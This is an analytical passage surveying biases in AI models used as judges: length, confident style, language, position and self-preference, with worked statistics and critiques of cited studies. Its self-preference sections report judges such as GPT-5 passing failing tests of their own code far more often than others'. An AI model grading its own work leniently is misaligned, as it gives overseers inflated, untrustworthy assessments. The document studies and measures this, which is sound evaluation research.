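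In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so a vote for the longer answer was a vote for the original. In the other 34 pairs, the longer answer came first, with no reversed copy to balance the order. A judge that always chose the first answer would therefore score (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36, which could explain all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. Position bias is less likely to explain the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because judging the pairs in both orders changed the verbosity scores by no more than 0.16.

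The test with truncated answers can't reveal verbosity bias, because the complete answer is both better and longer. A judge that only counted words would choose the complete answer every time, and so would one that always chose the first answer, because Soumik put the complete answer first. The results are most informative for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which showed no clear preference for length in the other test and so probably detected the missing content.

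A different design keeps natural answers and separates the pairs by which answer is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines length bias as

$$\text{accuracy when the better answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}.$$

A judge that is right on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second has a length bias of 0.20. Unlike a plain correlation, this measure doesn't count a preference for longer answers as bias when they are better. But the two groups contain different questions, and one group may be harder.

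*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 17.3% for language models used as judges and 12.9% for people, so people shared about three quarters of the judges' preference. *Play Favorites* (2025), which compares judges' ratings with human ones, also found that the judges rated longer texts higher.

Judges don't always favour longer answers. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15, and within the same kind of task it was positive for some models' answers and negative for others'. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but didn't get higher scores for it. Such a correlation makes a large, uniform bonus for length unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a small one. All these results most plausibly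 mean that some judges favour length, to a degree that depends on the task and the prompt, and that readers share part of this preference.

### Confident and grand wording in scientific ideas

Tone can also affect a judge that sees only one text. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 600 research ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding words, making the claims more confident or describing a grand vision. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. The judges scored 15 versions of each idea, including the original, for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

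Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, has three main measures. The Style Bias Index compares a styled version with a plain one and subtracts the effect of simple paraphrasing. The plain version drops out of the formula:

$$\left|(J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})\right| = \left|J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{para}}\right|.$$

The index is the average absolute difference between the scores for the styled version and the paraphrase. It shows how much the scores differ, but not whether confident or grand wording raises them. It also includes any random variation that would occur if the judge scored the same text again.

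The second measure is how often the judge gives a higher score to the version with better substance. The third is how often a good idea in plain language scores higher than a weak one in persuasive language. Averaged over the three amounts of background literature that the researchers supplied, the results for the general-purpose judges were:

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Better substance scored higher | Plain good idea beat persuasive weak one |
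|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.28 | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 14% | 12% |
| Average | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |

The averages of 50% and 55% are not equivalent to coin tosses, because equal scores count as failures. A judge that gave every version the same score would get 0% on both measures. Without Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the averages would be 62% and 70%.

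A judge can have a low Style Bias Index and still fail to recognise better substance. Qwen3.5 27B changed its scores less than Qwen3.5 4B when the style changed, but it also recognised better substance much less often. In an extreme case, OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.08 when given general literature from the idea's field, but it never scored the better version higher. Ji and colleagues rightly insist that the three measures be read together.

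Style had the largest effect on clarity, with an index of 1.19, followed by feasibility with 0.70. The effect on clarity is partly legitimate, because padding and grand language can make an idea harder to understand. If the five criteria count equally, leaving out clarity lowers the overall index from 0.57 to about 0.41. The effect on feasibility is harder to defend, since describing an experiment more confidently doesn't make it easier or harder to carry out.

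Human annotators who checked a sample of the rewrites found the scientific substance unchanged in about 93% of pairs and the perceived quality unchanged in about 90%. That last figure was lowest, at 82.5%, for the version that combined a grand vision, claims of novelty and practical promises. Some of the score changes may therefore be justified, though probably not most.

Changes in style also affected which ideas ranked highest. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in one style and compared the result with the plain ranking, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 changed. Every idea had the same style in each ranking, so a bonus that was equal for all of them would not have changed the order. The effect could be larger in a real competition, where some applicants write plainly and others don't.

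Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring didn't help. The average index was 0.58 with that instruction and 0.57 without it.

### Answers in different languages

The same content can also appear in another language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Each comparison paired a correct answer with a wrong one, with one in English and the other in a different language. The researchers told the judges to ignore the language of the answers.

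The measure of preference for English is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. This resembles the measure of length bias above, but here the same questions appear in both groups, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. All judges except GPT-5.1 received the answers in both orders.

Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but results varied when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for many languages, still preferred English almost every time. M-Prometheus 14B, a multilingual model trained for judging, usually preferred the answer in the same language as the question. That preference might suit a real user, who presumably wants a reply in their own language, but here the judge was told to ignore language.

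Language affects the judges' accuracy even when both answers are in the same language. The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap in accuracy between English and other languages was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. This is a loss of accuracy rather than a preference for one answer, and judging in both orders or matching the answers' style won't remove it.

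One explanation for the preference for English is familiarity, which may also make judges favour their own style. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading everything before it. If familiarity explained the whole effect, two answers with the same perplexity should be equally attractive in any language.

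Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity between the two answers, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus 14B was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to the statistical model improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

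These figures may understate the role of familiarity. Before measuring perplexity, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the exam answers to match each judge's usual phrasing, and they couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. Errors in the rewrites would weaken the measured link with perplexity and make the language itself seem more important than it is.

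## When a model judges its own output

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which graded their own answers in Magis-Bench, may have finished near the top because those answers were among the best. A strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives, so how often it picks its own is weak evidence of bias. Measuring self-preference requires an independent estimate of the answers' quality.

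### The DBG score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take this estimate from three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call the majority verdict of the three the gold judgment. The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}},$$

where each $w$ is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers win, first according to the judge and then according to the gold judges. Here are three judges that compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B:

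| Judge | Own wins, judge's verdict | Own wins, gold judgment | DBG, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

QwQ 32B chose its own answers almost every time, but the gold judges nearly always chose them too. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers in more than half of the comparisons, but rated them slightly lower than the gold judges did.

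The score is harder to compare across judges than it looks. Chen and colleagues model self-preference as a bonus $b$ that the judge adds to the quality gap $\delta$, much like the slot offset in the additive model of position bias. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the DBG score is the average of

$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta) \approx \sigma'(\delta)\, b.$$

The factor $\sigma'(\delta)$ is 0.25 for two equally good answers but only about 0.07 when one side wins 92% of the time, so the same bonus has much less effect in an uneven contest. In log-odds, the bonus is about 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.09 for QwQ 32B, so a DBG score eight times as large reflects a bonus only about twice as large. This conversion is rough because it treats every question as equally uneven. With 500 questions, QwQ's DBG score of 0.6 points could also easily be chance.

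The gold judgment also has errors. On 100 pairs of Llama answers, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Many disagreements cancelled out, so the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%), but the three-point gap is still larger than the DBG scores of several large judges.

Small judges had by far the highest DBG scores. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but a small model could also get a high score by judging at random. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it chose them 50% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 even though it had no preference for its own work.

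### Comparing with other models' bad answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They select questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the reference, and measure how often the judge votes for that one. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

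The results below are in percent. The third column follows from the other two.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General instructions | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 39.1 | 32.3 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
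| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B behaves like a random judge, splitting its votes almost evenly whether or not one of the answers is its own.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. In 44% of the experiments, no self-preference remained or the judge favoured the other model. The remaining 10.4% is an average of very different cases. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 9B kept a substantial preference for their own answers, while GPT-4 clearly preferred other summaries to its own. Some of these figures are based on few questions, such as 50 for Qwen2.5 72B.

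The control used by Roytburg and colleagues can correctly find no self-preference even when a leaderboard favours the judge. Suppose a judge and a rival model each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, with no overlap. The judge accepts half of the wrong answers to questions it couldn't solve, but only a tenth of those to questions it could. It then accepts ten of its own mistakes and two of its rival's, so it gives itself 90 and the rival 82 when both should score 80. The method would put self-preference at zero because this eight-point gap comes from which questions the judge could solve, not from who wrote the answers.

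The two answers also have to be equally bad, which is hard to guarantee when the task has no correct answer. As a check, Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between each judge's overall win rate and that of the models standing in for it. They got similar results when they used only stand-ins that had made the same mistake as the judge.

### When the judge sees only its own answer

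When a model grades one answer at a time, there is no pair of answers whose order can be swapped, so detecting self-preference requires a standard from outside the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses two benchmarks whose answers a program can check. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with unit tests. The judge reads one answer and decides whether it meets one criterion.

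The measure covers only criteria that the answer in fact fails:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failures}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges, including these:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
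| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code, a ratio of 20. GPT-5 writes strong code, so its bugs may be unusually hard to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 with GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 with Qwen3 235B. Difficulty therefore explains much of the original ratio, but not all of it.

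The remaining effect needn't come from GPT-5 recognising its own code. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it the same way when it judges, which would hide its own bug but not the other model's. Whatever the cause, this is a problem when a model checks its own work, because it is most likely to miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

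HealthBench pairs medical conversations with criteria that are often subjective, such as whether the tone is suitable. No program can check these, so the correct answer is taken to be the majority vote of five models. When GPT-5 disagrees with that majority, it is marked wrong even if it is right. But one of the five voters is GPT-oss-120B, a relative of GPT-5, which may hide some of GPT-5's bias. When OpenAI models are excluded from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rises from 1.54 to 1.67.

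A ratio also doesn't show how many criteria are affected. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of other models', while the small Gemma 3 4B passed 56% and 48%. Gemma's ratio is lower, at 1.16, but its gap in percentage points is larger. Gemma also favored itself more in the final scores, by 10.9 points out of 100 compared with 4.6 for GPT-5, after adjusting for how generous each judge was overall. GPT-5's smaller bonus may do more damage in practice, because a few points can decide the order of the leading models.

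### How order and authorship mix

In pairwise judging, the slot can imitate a preference for one's own answer or hide it. If the judge adds a bonus $s$ for its own answer to the content advantage $d$ and the slot offset $b$ of the additive model, the log-odds that it picks that answer are

$$d + s + b \ \text{ when it comes first}, \qquad d + s - b \ \text{ when it comes second}.$$

If the judge's own answer is always first, $b$ looks like self-preference. Averaging the two orders removes $b$ but does not separate $d$ from $s$, so a gold judgment or an equivalent control is still necessary.

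When only the verdicts are available, how contradictory pairs are counted can decide the result. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku compare its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. Haiku chose its own answer in both orders on 51.8% of the pairs and Llama's in both orders on 1.8%. On the other 46.4%, its verdict changed with the order. If these contradictory pairs are left out, Haiku's win rate in its own judgment is 96.6%. Chen and colleagues compared this with a win rate of 88.0% in the gold judgment and took the difference as a possible sign of bias. But if each contradictory pair counts as half a win, Haiku's rate is 75%, below the gold rate. The pairs with consistent verdicts are mostly those where one answer is much better, so dropping the rest probably inflates the stronger model's win rate.

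In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models, then gave the judges only pairs with nearly equal scores. A judge was counted as favouring its own answer if it picked that answer whether it was shown first or second. As a baseline, the judge also compared two answers by other models. The researchers designated one of these as the target and counted how often the judge picked it in both orders.

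| Judge | Picks own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference, points | Verdicts that change with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat Flash Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | about 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | about 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | about 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 | about 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | about 99% |

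The last column is estimated from the baseline. Because the target is arbitrary, a judge that keeps its choice after a swap should pick the target half of the time. Doubling the baseline therefore gives the share of pairs judged consistently, and the choices on the remaining pairs must have changed with the order. Llama 3.2 3B has no measurable self-preference only because it picks the same slot nearly every time. Choosing at random would have selected its own answer in both orders on a quarter of the pairs. Yang and colleagues screen for judges like Llama 3.2 3B with a separate test on pairs of clearly unequal quality.

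Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Self-preference is therefore not universal, and the direction of the bias can depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers here, but it was too lenient with its own code on LiveCodeBench.

The baseline can't subtract general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that prefers long answers will pick the longer of two answers by other models, but that answer is the target only half of the time, so the preference cancels out in the baseline. If the judge also writes long answers, the preference still affects comparisons with its own work. The differences in the table therefore include any preference for a style that the judge shares.

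### Recognition, predictability and shared style

In 2024, two papers proposed explanations for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable, and a model's own output is usually very predictable to it.

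If judges favored their own text only because it was more predictable, they would treat their own and other models' text alike when both were equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models by sorting all the outputs into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable group, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Something other than predictability seems to contribute to self-preference on LiveCodeBench and, very slightly, on HealthBench. But this group covers a quarter of all outputs, so a judge's own text may still be more predictable than the rest of the group. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a useful comparison.

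The same nine judges also had to say whether they had written each text. The ratio was higher for their own outputs when they recognised them:

| Benchmark | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

This agrees with the 2024 finding, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the leniency. A judge that finds no errors in a program may be more likely both to pass it and to say it wrote it. The study by Roytburg and colleagues also weakens the original evidence. It repeated the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues on the same two collections of news articles, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both voted for other models' worse summaries more often than for their own. But there were only 59 to 173 worse summaries per judge and collection, and GPT-5 decided which were worse.

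Style is another possible cause, so Chen and colleagues tried to remove it by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively or humorous style. Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. However, a strong model's rewrite may also improve the weaker answer. The gold judges would then choose that answer more often, and the DBG score of a small, partly random judge would fall even if its behaviour stayed the same.

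Training two models on the same collection of chatbot conversations had a similar effect. The score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. The models' answers presumably became more alike, which fits all three explanations.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select story elements instead of writing text. Ten recent models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made elements, 30 times over, and then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified the right model in 51% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

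Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues still found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It dropped to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which put at least 81% of their ratings for each criterion on two neighbouring scores. Excluding these two is reasonable, because a judge that gives all selections nearly the same score will seem to favour itself if the other judges score its own selections low.

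Self-preference averaged near zero but varied considerably between judges. When Chae and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for this variation, the standard deviation was roughly half a point. That is consistent with the mixture of positive and negative preferences that Yang and colleagues found. The experiment by Chae and colleagues still makes it unlikely that judges generally favour their own choices when neither style nor wording reveals which are theirs.

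### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues then told the judges that each selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Each selection appeared with both labels, so its content can't explain a change in score.

The label "your own" raised the score by an average of 0.43 points compared with the other label. Who had really made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how far each label moved them from their earlier, blind scores:

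| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labeled as someone else's. In a blind test, Qwen3.6 35B scored its own selections 0.90 points below the others. It still had the largest total shift when labels were shown, 0.65 points, so a blind test doesn't show how a judge will react to a label.

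The effect was smaller for research proposals, where the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. The label raised the novelty and excitement scores but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Perhaps the judges associate their own proposals with bolder ideas, but the experiment doesn't test this.

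### Reducing self-preference

Removing the author's name is the simplest remedy and has little downside. When a model revises its own draft, though, the conversation may still show that the draft is its own. Presenting the draft in a new conversation, without saying where it came from, removes that cue but not any preference based on style or shared mistakes. Chae and colleagues caution that it is unclear how reliably hiding authorship works in other settings.

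Using a different judge also deals with those causes, as long as the judge isn't closely related to the model it grades. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B was six times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of an unrelated model, and nine times as likely to pass GPT-5's. A leaderboard that only stops models from grading themselves can therefore leave much of the bias in place.

A committee of judges can dilute its members' preferences. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families, the ratio for GPT-5's code on LiveCodeBench fell from 20.2 to 4.2. GPT-5 was one of the five, so a committee without it might do better. Some of the 4.2 probably reflects bugs that are hard for any judge to find. On IFEval, the committee made no statistically reliable difference for any member.

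Consensus can also reduce accuracy when some judges are better than others. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 classified 97% of the test results correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 95%, while the other three judges scored between 65% and 79%. Those three can outvote the two best judges. The judges also make some of the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of them share.

Changing the task format may also help. Pombal and colleagues tested open models on IFEval and found clearly stronger self-preference when the judge compared two answers than when it checked one answer against a list of criteria. Yang and colleagues keep the comparison but have the judge choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on most of these criteria wins overall. They report that this reduced bias by 31.5% on average. However, the baseline they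 describe scores each answer on its own, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from separating the five criteria.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step, self-preference fell for some and rose for others, including several Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but a larger proportion of its mistakes were in its own favour, and its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

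## Judging in both orders and shuffling

The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite slots:

1. Send the judge the prompt with answer A in the first slot and answer B in the second.
2. Send the same prompt with B in the first slot and A in the second.
3. Translate both verdicts from slots back to answers. If the judge picks the first slot in the swapped prompt, that is a vote for B.
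4. Combine the two votes into one result.

A program that skips step 3 will count a judge that prefers A in both orders as inconsistent, because that judge picks the first slot and then the second. It will also count a judge that always picks the first slot as consistent.

### Combining the two verdicts

Researchers use several rules for step 4, which can give different results. Suppose A has a content advantage of $d = 0.4$ in the additive model and the first slot has an offset of $b = 0.8$. Without the offset, A would have a 0.599 probability of winning. With A in the first slot, its log-odds of winning are 1.2 and its probability is 0.77. With A in the second slot, its log-odds are −0.4 and its probability is 0.40. A judge that writes the more probable verdict therefore votes once for A and once for B.

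| Rule | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Call a tie when the verdicts disagree | Tie |
| Discard the pair when the verdicts disagree | No result |
| Average the two probabilities | A, 0.585 |
| Average the two log-odds | A, 0.599 |

Averaging the log-odds removes the offset, provided that $b$ is the same in both orders. Averaging the probabilities pulls the result towards one half, and more so when the offset is large. With $b = 3$, the average would be 0.518. In the additive model, the average probability still falls on the correct side of one half whenever $d$ isn't zero, so averaging probabilities always picks the right winner but understates the margin.

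Many providers hide token probabilities, but a judge can give each answer a score instead. Suppose A gets 9 and B gets 6 when A comes first, and A gets 7 and B gets 8 when B comes first. The two orders give different winners, but averaging each answer's scores gives 8 for A and 7 for B. Each answer has had the first slot once, so a fixed bonus for that slot cancels out when the averages are compared.

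Discarding contradictory pairs also removes the offset, but it exaggerates the difference between the answers. If the judge draws each verdict at random according to its probabilities, the odds that A wins both times rather than B are

$$e^{d+b} \cdot e^{d-b} = e^{2d}.$$

The offset cancels, but the log-odds become $2d$ instead of $d$. In the example, A wins 69% of the pairs that remain, although its true share is 60%. This is one reason to keep contradictory pairs in a win rate and count each pair as half a win for each side.

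The most common rule counts contradictory verdicts as a tie, which can discard a lot of information. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Language Model Council*, where 20 models judged answers to emotional dilemmas on a scale with two strengths of preference and no option for a tie. The average judge was consistent on only 49% of the pairs, so about half of its comparisons became ties. If a judge strongly preferred A in one order and slightly preferred B in the other, the result was a tie, even though averaging the two verdicts would have favoured A.

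Judges that contradicted themselves less often also separated the models more clearly. Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 75% of answer pairs and separated 73% of model pairs, meaning that their confidence intervals did not overlap. Qwen1.5 32B was consistent on 24% of answer pairs and separated 25% of model pairs. These judges are old models, but any judge that contradicted itself as often would lose as much information.

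### One random order per pair

Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments as judging it in both orders. Over a large dataset, each system appears first about half the time, so a preference for the first slot favours neither system. With only 80 questions, chance could easily put one system first 45 times and the other 35, an imbalance that alternating the order avoids.

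The bias can still affect any single verdict, which matters when that verdict serves as a training reward or decides between two drafts. In the example above, the judge would pick whichever answer came first, and nobody would notice the bias.

For a leaderboard, the second judgment improves precision less than one might expect. Take two equally good systems, $N$ questions and a judge with flip rate $f$ that always names a winner. The variance of the measured win rate is

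$$\frac{1}{4N} \text{ with one random order}, \qquad \frac{1-f}{4N} \text{ with both orders}.$$

At a flip rate of 10%, judging each pair of answers in both orders therefore reduces the variance by only 10%. Using the same number of judgments on twice as many questions would halve it. For a fixed number of judgments, using both orders reduces the variance more than adding questions only if more than half of the verdicts flip. This calculation ignores the cost of writing new questions and generating new answers, which can be much higher than the cost of judging.

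### Lists and rotations

When a judge ranks more than two answers, a single swap no longer covers every order. Six answers can appear in 720 orders, which is too many to test in practice. Rotation moves the last answer to the front before each new judgment, so six judgments put every answer in every position once. The user can then average each answer's rank or score across the six judgments.

Rotation still puts some pairs of answers in one order more often than the other. In the three rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, A comes before B twice and after it once. With six answers, A comes before its neighbour B in five of the six rotations. If reading A affects how the model represents B, as the causal mask allows, the imbalance could favour one of them. Adding the rotations of the reversed list corrects the imbalance and doubles the number of judgments, from six to twelve for six answers.

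### The order of scores in a rubric

A judge that scores a single answer can also have a position bias, because a rubric often lists the possible scores with a description of each. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats scoring with such a rubric as a multiple-choice question. The study used every rotation of the five scores and of the reversed list, so each score appeared in each position twice across ten orders. Averaged over these orders, an unbiased judge should choose each position 20% of the time.

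The results below are for SummEval, the collection of rated summaries. The last column shows how much the correlation with human ratings improved when the researchers averaged judgments from ten balanced orders instead of ten judgments in the normal order.

| Judge | Chose first option | Chose last option | Gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | +0.018 |
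| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | +0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | +0.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | +0.027 |

The researchers conclude that rotation brings scores closer to human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. The table supports this only loosely, because Qwen3.5 9B improved almost twice as much as Gemma 3 27B, which has by far the strongest bias.

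Some of the gain probably comes from finer scores rather than from reduced position bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten judgments in the same order nearly always returned the same whole number. Ten different orders can average to a fraction such as 3.7, which is closer to the fractional averages of three human raters. The study found that a higher temperature raised Qwen3.5 9B's correlation on another dataset from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias stayed the same. Comparing rotation with repeated judgments at a higher temperature would show how much of the gain comes from finer scores.

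Balancing the orders exactly doesn't seem to matter much, since ten random orders gave nearly the same correlations as ten balanced ones. Three orders provided about 70% of the improvement and five provided 87%, so a few random orders are enough for most purposes.

Changing the number of options doesn't eliminate the bias, which was usually weakest with three or five scores. For Gemma 3 27B, it was about twice as strong with nine scores as with five.

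When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. In the largest case, the average score for one criterion differed by 0.80 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions. Shuffling the scores within each criterion does not correct this. Correcting it requires shuffling the criteria as well, or asking about each one in a separate prompt.

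Order also affects which answer wins. Averaging scores over balanced orders, instead of using only the normal order, changed which of four answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of the questions, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS 120B, which has almost no average preference for a position, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of the questions. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because two of the four answers often get the same whole-number score but rarely the same average.

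### SAGE and the consistency of whole rankings

Judging every pair in both orders can also show whether a judge's preferences form a sensible ranking. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE to check this. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The six answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

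SAGE needs no human labels because it measures only consistency. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts don't match, including cases where a win becomes a tie. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts per question that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences must change.

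Feng and colleagues present the two measures as tests of different failures, local and global. But every mismatched pair requires at least one change by itself, so the second measure can't be lower than 15 times the first. The last column shows this minimum:

| Judge | Mismatched pairs, easy | Mismatched pairs, hard | Changes needed, hard | Minimum from mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
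| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 4.35 | 4.04 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 7.69 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| Human graders | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

Nearly all the inconsistency in the models' rankings therefore comes from pairs whose verdict changed after the swap. The preferences that survived the swap were mostly consistent with one another. This is partly automatic, because a mismatched pair can be placed in either order in the final ranking and so can't contradict the others. Still, a user who has already dealt with the mismatched pairs has little reason to check separately for circular preferences.

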